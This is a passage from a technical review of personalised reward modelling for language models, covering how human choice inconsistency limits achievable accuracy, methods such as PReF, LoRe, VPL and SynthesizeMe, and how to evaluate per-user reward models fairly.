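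If a person makes the same choice 75% of the time when shown a comparison again, they pick their usual answer about 85% of the time, assuming that rate is the same for every comparison and the two choices are independent. A reward model that always predicted the usual answer would therefore be right about 85% of the time, whereas the person's earlier choice matches their later one only 75% of the time. The earlier choice predicts less well because it is sometimes not the person's usual answer.

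That calculation assumes every comparison is equally hard. Suppose instead that the person has a firm preference on half of the comparisons and flips a coin on the rest. Repeat agreement is still 75%, because the person repeats all the firm choices and half the coin flips. But the best possible model is now right only 75% of the time, because it predicts all the firm choices and half the coin flips.

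These two cases are the extremes. For any mixture of easy and hard comparisons,

a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

The ceiling is at least a, because p is at least p² + (1 − p)² whenever p is 0.5 or more. The ceiling reaches its upper limit only if all comparisons are equally hard.

| Repeat agreement | Lowest possible ceiling | Highest possible ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
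| 68% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Showing each item a third time doesn't narrow the range, because in both of the 75% examples the person gives the same answer all three times on 62.5% of items. A fourth showing helps, because the answers then split two against two on 9% of items if all comparisons are equally hard, and on 19% if half are coin flips.

Memory can make even the lower limit too high. If a person remembers a share m of their first answers and repeats them, the observed agreement is m + (1 − m)a, where a is their agreement on the remaining items. Someone who guesses between two options every time but remembers half of the guesses appears 75% consistent, yet no model could predict their first answers more than half the time. Waiting longer before the retest, hiding earlier answers and reshuffling the items all reduce this problem. But a long delay also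 gives people time to change their minds, which lowers agreement. A ceiling estimated from a retest weeks later may therefore be too low for held-out choices made in the same sitting as the training data.

Measuring one person's consistency also takes many repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15–20 repeated items per person, with 20 or more other items in between, and estimate that this adds about 5% to the cost of a typical project. That many repeats can catch someone who clicks at random. But if a person repeats 15 out of 20 choices, the 95% confidence interval for their consistency is 53% to 89%, far too wide to establish that person's ceiling.

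### Repeated choices in practice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) comes closest to the ideal test. It examined whether people like responses that draw on stored information about them. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT history and compared responses written with and without that information. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

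People who had first called a response "much better" chose it again 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". We would expect stronger preferences to be more consistent, but with 46 and 29 comparisons, the difference could easily be chance. The overall figure is also uncertain. Its 95% interval is roughly 57% to 78%, even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent. A move to "about the same" counted as a change, so the formula for two-way choices applies only approximately.

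Taken at face value, 68% repeat agreement implies that a model's maximum accuracy is between 68% and 80%. The best pooled model that Chen and colleagues tested on PRISM was right about 67% of the time. If PRISM's participants were as consistent as these ten people, personalisation could raise that accuracy by at most 1 to 13 percentage points. This is only an illustration, because the two groups judged different kinds of responses, but it shows that a single agreement figure is compatible with a wide range of possible gains.

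Because of this inconsistency, the memory researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" judgements, where it reached 72.8% accuracy. With 73.9% repeat agreement, the highest possible accuracy on these judgements is between 74% and 85%, so the model could be close to that limit or well below it. Leaving out the weaker preferences also makes the test easier than everyday use.

In a much larger study outside the field of language models, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions gave eight features of each patient, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the features and the patients' positions reshuffled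 to make the repeats harder to recognise. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions saw each of these six choices at least six times.

On average, between 6% and 20% of a person's answers to a repeated choice differed from their most common answer. This share estimates 1 − p, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with a repeat agreement rate. A p of 0.94 corresponds to 89% repeat agreement, and a p of 0.80 to 68%. So people were about as consistent on the hardest kidney choices as the ten participants were when judging responses. True consistency is probably somewhat lower, because someone who guesses six times will still give their most common answer 66% of the time on average.

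People were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They changed their answers more often when the features were evenly balanced, which suggests that inconsistency is concentrated in close decisions. If so, the highest achievable accuracy is below the upper limit.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session and measured how well the models' predictions agreed, using a statistic similar to kappa. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Some of the disagreement must come from estimation error, since each model was fitted to only 60 choices.

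Inconsistent participants were also harder to predict. A personal neural network's error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants whose repeated answers and fitted models were both unstable than for those whose answers and models were both stable. Noise may not explain the whole gap. The unstable participants tended to consider more features, which may also have made their decision rules harder to learn from the same amount of data.

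Some participants relied more heavily on their most important feature as the sessions went on. They might have been settling on a considered view or getting tired, and their choices alone couldn't show which. A reward model should reflect the first kind of change but not the second.

### Ratings compared with rankings

PRISM-X compares two sets of judgements each participant made about the same language models, but it doesn't test consistency over time. After talking with all four models, participants ranked them and also rated each one from 0 to 100. Kirk and colleagues converted each person's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the one the person had given directly. Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.57, which means that, if no ratings tied, an average of about 4.7 of the six possible pairs of models were in the same order. The same model came first in both rankings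 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

Participants gave both answers in the same assessment, about the same conversations, so changes of taste can't explain much of the mismatch. The way researchers ask the question evidently affects the answer. Participants' highest rating and highest bid for a hypothetical subscription went to the same model 72.3% of the time. Behaviour matched their stated judgements less well. The model a person wrote to first, or wrote to most, was their favourite in only about 30–39% of cases.

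Kirk and colleagues use the 0.57 and 68.8% as a ceiling for language models prompted to imitate each participant. The better of their two main simulations reached a tau of 0.22 and picked the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time. The human figures aren't a true ceiling, though, because if people ranked the models carefully but rated them carelessly, a good simulation could predict their rankings better than their ratings did.

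Ratings and rankings also differ in how often they produce ties. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators treated two responses as equal in 40.8% of cases when they rated each separately, and in 30.9% when they compared them directly. Different people appear to have given the ratings and the rankings, so the study's other mismatches between the two methods reflect both individual inconsistency and disagreement between people.

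### Whether inconsistent answers are preferences at all

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of the answers used to train reward models don't express a preference. They draw on research going back to the 1960s, which found that people often answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and answer differently when asked again.

PRISM had no planned repeats, but some participants rated near-identical exchanges more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which one person had scored exchanges with near-identical prompts. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale. One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

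The 20% is an imperfect measure of inconsistency because the responses were identical in only 65 of the 136 pairs. In the other 71, the person may have liked one response better. The paper also reports that the typical participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This figure seems to come from a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs in the paper's robustness checks. That pool probably consists mostly of pairs of different responses to the same opening prompt, since PRISM participants saw up to four responses to each one, which yields up to about 48,000 such pairs. People had good reason to score these responses differently.

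The researchers then classified the 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all identical.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference about the content | 25 | A polite greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot, and it depends on what comes to mind | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
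| Measurement artefact: the person misreads the response or the task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

These proportions apply only to inconsistent answers, because the researchers selected all 44 cases for having scores that differed by at least 15 points. The 25 cases classed as non-attitudes are 57% of that group but less than 4% of the 683 pairs. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers thought anyone could have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that they classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes.

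Some of the 44 may not be repeats over time either. After the opening turn, PRISM participants saw two replies from the same model, which could be identical. In one of the examples, the same person gave ratings of 90 and 59 to a reply to "Do you want to change the topic?" in the middle of a conversation about slavery. The person more likely saw two identical replies together than had the same conversation twice. They may have scored them differently because they felt they had to pick a winner. Identical replies shown together can't fully explain the three ratings of the greeting, since only two replies appeared at a time after the opening turn.

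Ghafouri and colleagues also removed the less consistent annotators from PluriHarms, which changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, so keeping only that half would raise the overall mean by about half as much. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, keeping only the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, while keeping only the less consistent half changed it on 11. This suggests that some of the effect comes from discarding half the annotators, regardless of which half.

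The measure of inconsistency may also favour strict raters. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within one type of harm with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A strict rater who puts every privacy prompt near 100 counts as more consistent than a more permissive one who distinguishes between mild and serious cases. The paper doesn't test whether filtering annotators this way improves a reward model.

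One reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that richer noise models already solve the problem, because a Bradley-Terry model can include a separate noise level for each person and each item. This is largely right for predicting choices. Someone with no view about two greetings will pick each half the time, which Bradley-Terry represents as equal rewards. The best expected accuracy on that item is 50%, whether researchers call this indifference or a non-attitude.

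Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the four categories call for different remedies, and that some inconsistency is biased in one direction. The point about bias is a good one. If people favour whichever response is on the right, a reward model that is given the positions can learn the habit, which will raise its held-out accuracy. Researchers can't tell from a noise model that they should remove this habit. They also need repeated judgements, which most datasets don't have, before they can use a noise model to tell whether an unusual choice reflects a person's taste or a slip.

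The harm that wrong judgements do to a reward model also depends on which ones are wrong. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH after reversing some of its labels. Reversing a random 10% reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the 30% of pairs closest in quality nearly destroyed the reward signal, but reversing the 30% with the clearest winners left it largely intact. People seem to be least consistent on close pairs, but they don't reverse all of them, so their inconsistency probably does less damage than the reversals in this experiment.

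On balance, the PRISM data support the claim that some ratings express no preference, but not that many do. Ghafouri and colleagues argue more convincingly for collecting repeated judgements, which are needed to estimate how common such ratings are.

### Stated preferences after two years

At the end of the 2025 PRISM-X experiment, participants reread the description of ideal AI behaviour that they had written in 2023. Of the 530 participants, 488 (92%) agreed that it still represented their preferences, even though the share using language models daily had risen from 5% to 32%.

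But showing people their own earlier words encourages them to agree. In one experiment in Wu's study, 50 people chose between two AI responses and then explained their choice. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report the switch in 91% of 200 such trials, and some defended the switched response using details found only in it. People who accept a rejected response as their own choice will probably even more readily endorse a statement they really wrote.

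Participants' later edits suggest less stability than the 92%. When Kirk and colleagues invited them to edit the old statement until it reflected their current preferences, 248 (46.8%) made changes. The researchers describe these edits as small, but they averaged 121 characters among those who made any, or roughly 20 words, and the original statements in PRISM averaged only 40 words. Some people only tidied the wording, but others added exceptions, replaced rules or set new limits on what the AI should do. Across the whole group, the only theme that became significantly more common was a wish for personalised guidance, which rose from 42% of participants to 50%.

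In a stronger test, people would write a new statement before seeing their old one. Even then, people whose statements stayed the same might still judge the same responses differently. PRISM-X couldn't check this because its participants wrote new prompts and judged new responses.

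## How a reward model is fitted to one user

The typical PRISM participant rated 19 turns of conversation, and might have rated some of them differently on another day. That is too little evidence to build a reward model from, so nearly every design also uses other people's judgements. The designs differ in what they share between users, what they fit to each user, and how they estimate the user-specific part from a few choices.

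### A separate model for each user

The obvious approach is to train a reward model only on one person's comparisons. In principle, it can represent any taste, and other people's preferences can't distort it. But *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) notes that a reward model typically needs thousands of comparisons. Hardly anyone has supplied that many. One exception is the TL;DR dataset, in which 40 annotators judged an average of about 4,000 pairs of summaries each, according to *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025).

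A neural network trained only on one user's 20 comparisons can fit them perfectly in many ways, most of which predict the twenty-first no better than chance. It also has to learn from scratch the preferences that almost all users share, such as that an answer should address the question. In tests with simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a separate model for each user took about 25 times as much data per user as their method, which shares most of the model across users.

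### Shared features and personal weights

Three teams proposed essentially the same way of sharing in 2025. Shenfeld and colleagues called theirs PReF, Bose and colleagues called theirs LoRe, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, called theirs a reward-feature model. In each, the network gives a response K scores instead of one. These scores, φ_1 to φ_K, are the same for everyone. User u has K personal weights, and the reward is the weighted sum

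r_u(x, y) = w_u1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK φ_K(x, y), or w_u · φ(x, y) for short.

The idea comes from recommender systems, which predict someone's film ratings from a few dimensions of taste that many viewers share. A film recommender can store a row of numbers for every film, but there are too many possible responses to do the same, so a network computes each response's features from its text.

Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss with the personal reward inserted:

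−ln σ(w_u · (φ(x, chosen) − φ(x, rejected))).

Training adjusts the features and all the training users' weights together. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only that user's K weights are fitted. This is ordinary logistic regression, which is quick and has no misleading local optima. Barreto and colleagues fitted new users with 10 to 30 comparisons, and Shenfeld and colleagues with 10 to 20. The LoRe team had fewer than four comparisons on average per new PRISM user.

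The features have to come from training that distinguishes between people. Barreto and colleagues also fitted personal weights to the internal features of an ordinary pooled model, and the result was no better than the pooled model. Pooled training does little to preserve a feature that half the users like and half dislike.

They also proved a bound on how much a model's average loss on the training data can differ from its loss on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never reaches zero, however many comparisons each rater supplies. For a fixed budget, it is tightest when every comparison comes from a different rater. In practice, one comparison per rater is too few, because it gives almost no information about that rater's weights. Still, the result suggests that a dataset for learning features should favour many raters over many comparisons per rater.

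### An example with length and warmth

Suppose the features are length and warmth, in that order. Ana's weights are (2, 1) and Ben's are (−2, 1), so both like warmth, but Ana likes long answers and Ben likes short ones. They compare two responses, one long and matter-of-fact with features (1, 0) and the other short and warm with features (0, 1).

Ana's reward is 2 for the long response and 1 for the short, warm one, so she picks the long response with probability σ(1), or 73%. Ben's rewards are −2 and 1, so he picks the short one 95% of the time. A pooled model trained equally on both users would give length a weight of about zero, because their choices cancel out. It would predict that they both prefer the short, warm response, which is wrong for Ana.

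Now a new user, Cleo, makes four choices. Only the difference between the chosen and rejected features matters.

| Cleo's choice | Difference in length | Difference in warmth |
|---|---|---|
| The shorter of two equally warm responses | −1 | 0 |
| The warmer of two equally long responses | 0 | 1 |
| A longer, warmer response over a shorter, cooler one | 1 | 1 |
| The much shorter of two equally warm responses | −2 | 0 |

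Many sets of weights fit all four choices. Multiplying any of these sets by ten improves the fit, so the weights would grow forever if nothing limited them. PReF prevents this by adding a penalty on the squared weights. With a penalty of 0.25 × (w_1² + w_2²), the first three choices give Cleo weights of about (−0.26, 1.10), and the fourth moves them to (−0.70, 1.21). She seems to like warmth and, less strongly, brevity. The model now predicts that she would pick the short, warm response over the long, matter-of-fact one 87% of the time.

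If Cleo had mistakenly picked the longer response in the fourth comparison, her weights would have been about (0.41, 0.96), and the model would have predicted that she likes long answers. Fitting two weights takes few comparisons, but there must be enough for her correct choices to outweigh her mistakes.

PReF tries to reduce the number of comparisons a user has to make by choosing which pairs of responses to show. It picks the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the weights the user might still have. If a user had so far seen only pairs that differed in warmth, it would look for a pair that differed in length. In the team's simulations, 15 comparisons chosen this way did as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

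### Opposite tastes and non-negative weights

PReF and the reward-feature model allow negative weights, but LoRe requires each user's weights to be zero or more and to add up to one. With length and warmth as the features, a LoRe user's weights are therefore (a, 1 − a), with a between 0 and 1. Ana's can be set to (2/3, 1/3), which ranks every response as her original weights do. The closest available weights for Ben are (0, 1), which don't capture his preferences because they ignore length and leave any two equally warm responses tied.

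If every feature scores one response above another, every non-negative combination of those features does too, so no user's reward can reverse the order. LoRe can therefore fit Ben only by learning a third feature for brevity, equal to minus length. Weights of 0 on length, 1/3 on warmth and 2/3 on brevity then describe him exactly. LoRe learns its features from data, so it may well find a brevity feature, but it needs two features where a model that allows negative weights needs one. It also needs training users who like brevity. A model that allows negative weights could learn a length feature from people who like long answers to different degrees, and still give Ben a negative weight on it.

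But the restriction can prevent a bad fit. If everyone in training preferred relevant answers, all of LoRe's features will probably reward relevance, in which case an unlucky set of four comparisons cannot make the fitted model favor irrelevant answers. A model that allows negative weights has to rely on its penalty to prevent this.

Fixing the sum of the weights also removes information about how consistently the user chooses. Weights of (2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1) rank all responses identically, so they have the same held-out pairwise accuracy, but the second set describes a user who is close to guessing.

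### Limits of weighted features

Real features have no labels like "length" and "warmth", and different features with different weights can produce the same rewards. For example, if the features were "length plus warmth" and "length minus warmth", weights of 1.5 and 0.5 would leave all of Ana's scores unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 name each of PReF's features from the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. The names included "Informal vs. Formal" and resembled the traits the team had given its simulated users. For real users, there is no list of traits to check the names against.

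A weighted sum can also only combine tastes that the features already express. If the only feature for length is length itself, the model can't represent a user who likes medium answers best, because its score either always rises or always falls with length. A more flexible network could learn a feature that peaks at medium length, if enough training users had that taste. A related design called PAL handles this case more directly by representing each user as an ideal point and scoring responses by how close they are to it.

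More features allow finer distinctions, but each one adds a weight to estimate from the new user's few comparisons. With 40 comparisons per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six features.

PReF also requires different people to have judged the same response pairs, because its training starts by breaking down a table of users and response pairs into a few main patterns. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the team added judgements from language models playing users, about 50 for each prompt. PReF's results on PRISM are therefore mostly about simulated people.

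The reported gains are largest when the users are simulated:

- **Reward features.** Barreto and colleagues simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. With ten choices from each new user, the model predicted about 70% of the others and beat the pooled model. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten choices in their prompts, did no better than chance.
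- **PReF.** With fewer than ten answers from each simulated user, it improved on a pooled model by 10–15% on a measure of how well rewards separate chosen from rejected responses. In a test with 28 real volunteers, PReF learned each person's weights from 15 choices. The volunteers then preferred its adjusted responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57% to 77%.
- **LoRe.** For new users, it ordered 93.3% of pairs correctly with simulated users, against 86.4% for a pooled model. With real TL;DR annotators the figures were 66.7% and 64.3%. With real PRISM participants they were 71.0% and 61.0%, but later researchers found a fault in that evaluation.

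The volunteers' preference for PReF's responses is encouraging, but some of it could come from changes that most people would like. Comparing these responses with ones adjusted for a different volunteer would have separated that general improvement from the effect of personalization.

### Inferring a hidden vector from examples

Variational preference learning (VPL) skips the fitting step by training a second network, the encoder, to turn a user's choices directly into a description of the user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced it in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024).

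A language model first converts each prompt and response into a vector. The encoder combines the chosen and rejected vectors for each comparison, then combines the comparisons. Its output is a bell-shaped probability distribution over a hidden vector z, with a mean that represents its best estimate of the user and a variance that represents its uncertainty. The reward model then scores a new response using both the response and a z drawn from that distribution. Training minimises

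−ln σ(r(chosen, z) − r(rejected, z)) + D(q, prior),

where q is the user's distribution and D measures how far it departs from a standard one, the prior. The first term rewards a z that predicts the user's choices. The second stops the encoder from drawing elaborate conclusions about each user from thin evidence.

A new user compares a few pairs of responses, and the encoder computes their z from those choices in one pass. Poddar and colleagues imagine a short survey of two to eight questions. A network combines z with the response, so the reward can depend on z in any way, and the model can represent users with opposite tastes.

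The encoder has to infer a new user's preferences from patterns it learned from other users, and nothing corrects it if it gets them wrong. When Bose and colleagues gave VPL more comparisons from each new user, its vectors hardly changed and its accuracy improved little. Sparse data can also cause posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every user nearly the same distribution and the personalised reward model becomes a pooled one.

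Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which responses have separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They simulated two types of user, one who always picks the more helpful response and one who always picks the more honest one. A reward model built on GPT-2 reached 74.8% accuracy with VPL, compared with 49.8% for a pooled model. With four types, accuracy was 61.5% with VPL and 53.5% for the pooled model. The team had removed the pairs on which all types agreed, so with two types a pooled model could hardly do better than chance. Real users agree much more often, which leaves less room for VPL to improve on a pooled model.

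The team also found that the scale of the rewards can differ between users, which matters once a policy trains on them. If one user's scores range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 100, a policy trained for both would mostly learn to please the second. The team therefore replaces each score with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data. This average always lies between 0 and 1 and amounts to a Borda count for a single user.

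A hidden user vector can also be fed directly into the policy, as in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, which trains the user model and the language model together.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

The Variational Reward Factorization of Lee and colleagues combines VPL's encoder with shared features. The encoder turns each of a user's comparisons into a bell curve over a space of tastes. The method then multiplies these curves together, which gives narrower curves more weight. For example, if one comparison gives a curve centered at 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives a curve centered at 0 with a variance of 4, the combined curve is centered at 0.8 with a variance of 0.8.

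Each shared feature has a bell curve in the same space as the user's. A feature gets more weight the closer its curve is to the user's in position and width. The weights are non-negative and add up to one, so the method has the same difficulty as LoRe with opposite tastes. An extra term in training pushes the features' curves apart, which should encourage contrasting features.

The method also becomes less confident when a user's features disagree. Suppose a user's weights are one half each on two features, and the first favours response A by 3 points while the second favours B by 1. The average difference is 1, which Bradley-Terry would turn into a 73% chance of preferring A. The variance of the two differences is 4, and the formula

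σ(mean / √(1 + π × variance / 8))

lowers the prediction to 65%. This never changes which response comes out ahead, so it can only improve accuracy indirectly, through training.

On real PRISM participants, accuracy was 61.8%, compared with 60.1% for a pooled model. The predicted probabilities improved more, with the average gap between them and how often the predictions came true falling from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points.

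However, the variance of the combined curve, which measures uncertainty, shrinks with every comparison, even when the comparisons conflict. In the example above, it would still be 0.8 if the second comparison had suggested −5 instead of 0. For a user who contradicts themselves, the variance stays high only if the encoder has marked their individual choices as uninformative.

### Describing the user in words

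Other designs replace the vector with text, which people can read and a language model can interpret.

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built *SynthesizeMe!* for users with about 5 to 15 comparisons. A language model guesses which response the user chose in some of these comparisons and gives a reason for each guess. The method discards the reasons behind wrong guesses. It repeats this process with ten random selections of comparisons and keeps the set of reasons that best predicts the user's other choices. The language model then writes a persona from those reasons, and a similar search picks the most useful of the user's past choices as examples. The persona and examples go into the prompt of a language model that acts as a judge, or into the input of a trained reward model.

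A correct guess doesn't prove that the reason behind it was right. Suppose three of a user's comparisons are used to test each set of reasons. A worthless set has a one in eight chance of predicting all three correctly. If ten such sets were tested and their results were independent, there would be a 74% chance that at least one predicted all three correctly.

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on real users from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models on their own prompts. With a large Llama model as the judge, the full method raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. The examples raised accuracy at least as much without the persona. The persona alone slightly reduced the large judge's accuracy on both datasets, though personas did help a smaller judge.

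A pooled reward model fine-tuned on the same kind of data did better than any of the judges, at 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding the personas and examples to it made no clear difference. The test may also overstate how well personalised judges perform, because the team kept only comparisons on which several unpersonalised judges disagreed.

The personas are somewhat related to what people say they want. A language model compared them with the wishes PRISM participants wrote down, and found a strong match for 56.1% of personas from the largest Llama model. It also found a strong match for 46–47% of random pairings, so many of the personas and wishes must be quite generic.

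PLUS, from Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, trains the language model that writes the description. One model summarises the user, and a reward model scores responses with the summary in its input. Training alternates between them. The reward model learns to predict choices from the current summaries, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the summariser, whose reward is

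ln σ(r(chosen | summary) − r(rejected | summary)).

A summary of a user counts as good if it helps the reward model predict what the user chose. Nam and colleagues found that untrained summarisers tended to describe what someone had talked about instead of the kind of answer they liked, which helps little when the topic changes. The training doesn't require a summary to be true, so a false one that predicted the user's choices equally well would score just as high.

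On benchmarks with simulated users, they report 11–77% higher accuracy than a pooled model. These are presumably relative gains, since accuracy can rise by at most 50 percentage points from a baseline of 50%.

In two designs from 2026, the model also writes out standards for judging the response. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to turn a user's preferences into a persona and a scoring rubric that suit the situation, with criteria such as depth, nuance or "Philosophical Engagement". To make up for sparse data, the method groups similar users into prototypes. When it scores a response, it can combine several rubrics for the same user and add the preferences of similar users. This should reduce noise, but it could also average out a user's unusual preferences.

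*P-GenRM* reports an average improvement of about 2.3% over earlier methods on benchmarks drawn from real Chatbot Arena and PRISM users, and combining rubrics and similar users added about 3%. The pooled model was again competitive in the same tests, scoring 67–71% on Chatbot Arena and about 63% on PRISM.

*P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) generates a checklist from the user's history. Training gives more weight to criteria that separate the responses a user preferred from those they rejected. A criterion such as "answers the question" may matter to everyone and still get little weight if both responses usually meet it. Seo and Lee report that the checklists improve reward accuracy, including on data unlike the training data.

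### Using a user's own statement

Of these designs, PLUS can make the most use of what users say about themselves. Its summariser can work from past conversations and written instructions as well as choices, and users can read and correct the summary. SynthesizeMe also produces text that a user could edit, but it needs comparisons to check its inferences. P-GenRM and P-Check derive their criteria from a user's past preferences and interactions, although a preference the user writes down could in principle serve as a criterion too.

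The reward-feature model, PReF, LoRe and both variational methods learn about a user only from choices. If Cleo says "keep it short", they cannot use the request, because none of their learned features reliably represents length. Barreto and colleagues point out that developers could add hand-made features for qualities such as safety or factuality. A hand-made length feature could represent Cleo's request, though someone would still have to decide how much weight "keep it short" implies.

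Shenfeld and colleagues compared PReF, which learns from a user's choices between responses, with following the instructions that PRISM participants had written for an ideal model. Responses that followed the instructions beat unpersonalised ones 61.9% of the time, while PReF's responses won 76.7% of the time after five choices and 80.2% after ten. However, language models simulating the users made those choices, and a language model judged the responses. This probably favoured PReF, since a simulated user's choices are likely to be more consistent than a real person's and closer to the judge's own choices.

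## Testing reward models on a user's own held-out choices

A personalised reward model can beat a pooled one for reasons that have nothing to do with the user. Its training data may include part of the test, or it may be better at predicting preferences that nearly everyone shares. Most reported gains on real users are only a few percentage points, so small faults in a test can account for them.

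### What a sound test needs

The test choices have to be new to the model, and splitting pairs of responses at random doesn't ensure this. Suppose a PRISM participant scores four responses to one prompt 90, 70, 40 and 20, which makes six pairs. If researchers sort the pairs into training and test sets at random, the model may train on the first response beating the second and the second beating the third, then be tested on the first against the third. It can answer correctly just by having memorised the responses. A personalised model has extra weights for each user, so it can memorise more, and the leak probably inflates its test accuracy more than the pooled model's.

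Holding out whole turns stops this, but holding out whole conversations is safer because later turns usually stay on the same subject. Otherwise, a model could learn how someone reacts to that subject without learning what they like in general.

The pooled baseline should use the same underlying language model as the personalised model and learn from the same people's choices, because an off-the-shelf reward model is too easy to beat. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that an off-the-shelf model ordered 63.6% of held-out pairs correctly on one split of Community Alignment. A shared reward fitted to Community Alignment reached 70.5%, while one fitted to PRISM reached 59.8%. A personalised model trained on Community Alignment could therefore beat the off-the-shelf model by about seven points even if its personalised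 component had no effect.

An other-user control tests whether a reward model has learned preferences specific to one user, by scoring that user's choices with a reward model fitted to someone else. If Ben's reward model predicts Ana's choices as well as her own does, hers has learned something about people in general but nothing specific to Ana.

A method may find no personal tastes because the data contain none or because the method can't detect them. Researchers can partly distinguish these cases by adding known tastes to the data and checking whether the method recovers them.

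Researchers also need to repeat their runs. Eldagla and colleagues found that the random starting point alone moved validation accuracy by about 3 points in either direction, more than most gains from personalisation reported for real users.

### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla and colleagues built a model that makes the personal part easy to remove. Like LoRe, it gives each response a few shared features and each user a set of weights on them. But it splits the weights in two:

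w_u = w̄ + δ_u,

where w̄ is the same for everyone and δ_u is user u's departure from it. In the earlier example, Ana's weights on length and warmth were (2, 1) and Ben's were (−2, 1). Their shared part is (0, 1), a liking for warmth, and their personal parts are (2, 0) and (−2, 0). Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a pooled reward model.

The full reward is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u).

Here e(x, y) is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, computes from the prompt and response. The matrix V turns those numbers into features. Training adjusts V and all the weights but leaves the existing model unchanged. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with separate penalties on the size of the shared and personal parts. The weights can be negative, unlike LoRe's.

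The main test used 200 English-speaking users of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs per user. Each choice among four responses yields three pairs, so the median user probably made about 75 choices. The team held out 20% of the turns for testing and another 20% for choosing the penalties. They split the data by turn rather than by conversation, which should, if anything, have helped the personal part.

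The full model ordered about 67% of held-out pairs correctly, 3 percentage points more than the off-the-shelf model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by 0.07 points, or about six of the 9,010 test pairs, which is less than the 0.19-point spread between runs. In the other-user control, a user's own reward performed about as well as a stranger's on both Community Alignment and PRISM.

Too strong a penalty could have caused this by shrinking the personal weights toward zero. The first round of tuning did pick the strongest penalty available for those weights. But the team then tried nine strengths, including no penalty, and found no gain with any of them. They also found no gain when they looked separately at the 141 users with at least 200 pairs and the 37 with at least 250.

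The model was tested on new users by fitting it to 140 people, freezing the features and shared weights, and then learning only δ_u for each of the other 60.

| Pairs from each new user | Shared weights only | With personal weights | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

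Personal weights never helped, and when fitted to five or ten pairs they seem to have mostly captured noise. The shared weights were still almost 3 points better than the off-the-shelf model on people whose data wasn't used to fit them. The team also split 941 users into two halves and fitted a model to each. The model from one half ordered 67.0% of the other half's pairs correctly, compared with 67.2% for that half's own model.

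LoRe did worse on the same data. It memorised people's choices in the training pairs, ordering 99.5% of them correctly, but did not learn the preferences behind them. It ordered only 61% of the test pairs correctly, fewer than the off-the-shelf model.

### Recovering planted tastes

For the first control, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 synthetic users, each with strong likes and dislikes among ten qualities such as formatting and creativity. A language model wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, covering the high and low ends of every quality. All the users judged the same responses. If each user had seen only responses written for them, a pooled model could have scored well by spotting which responses those were.

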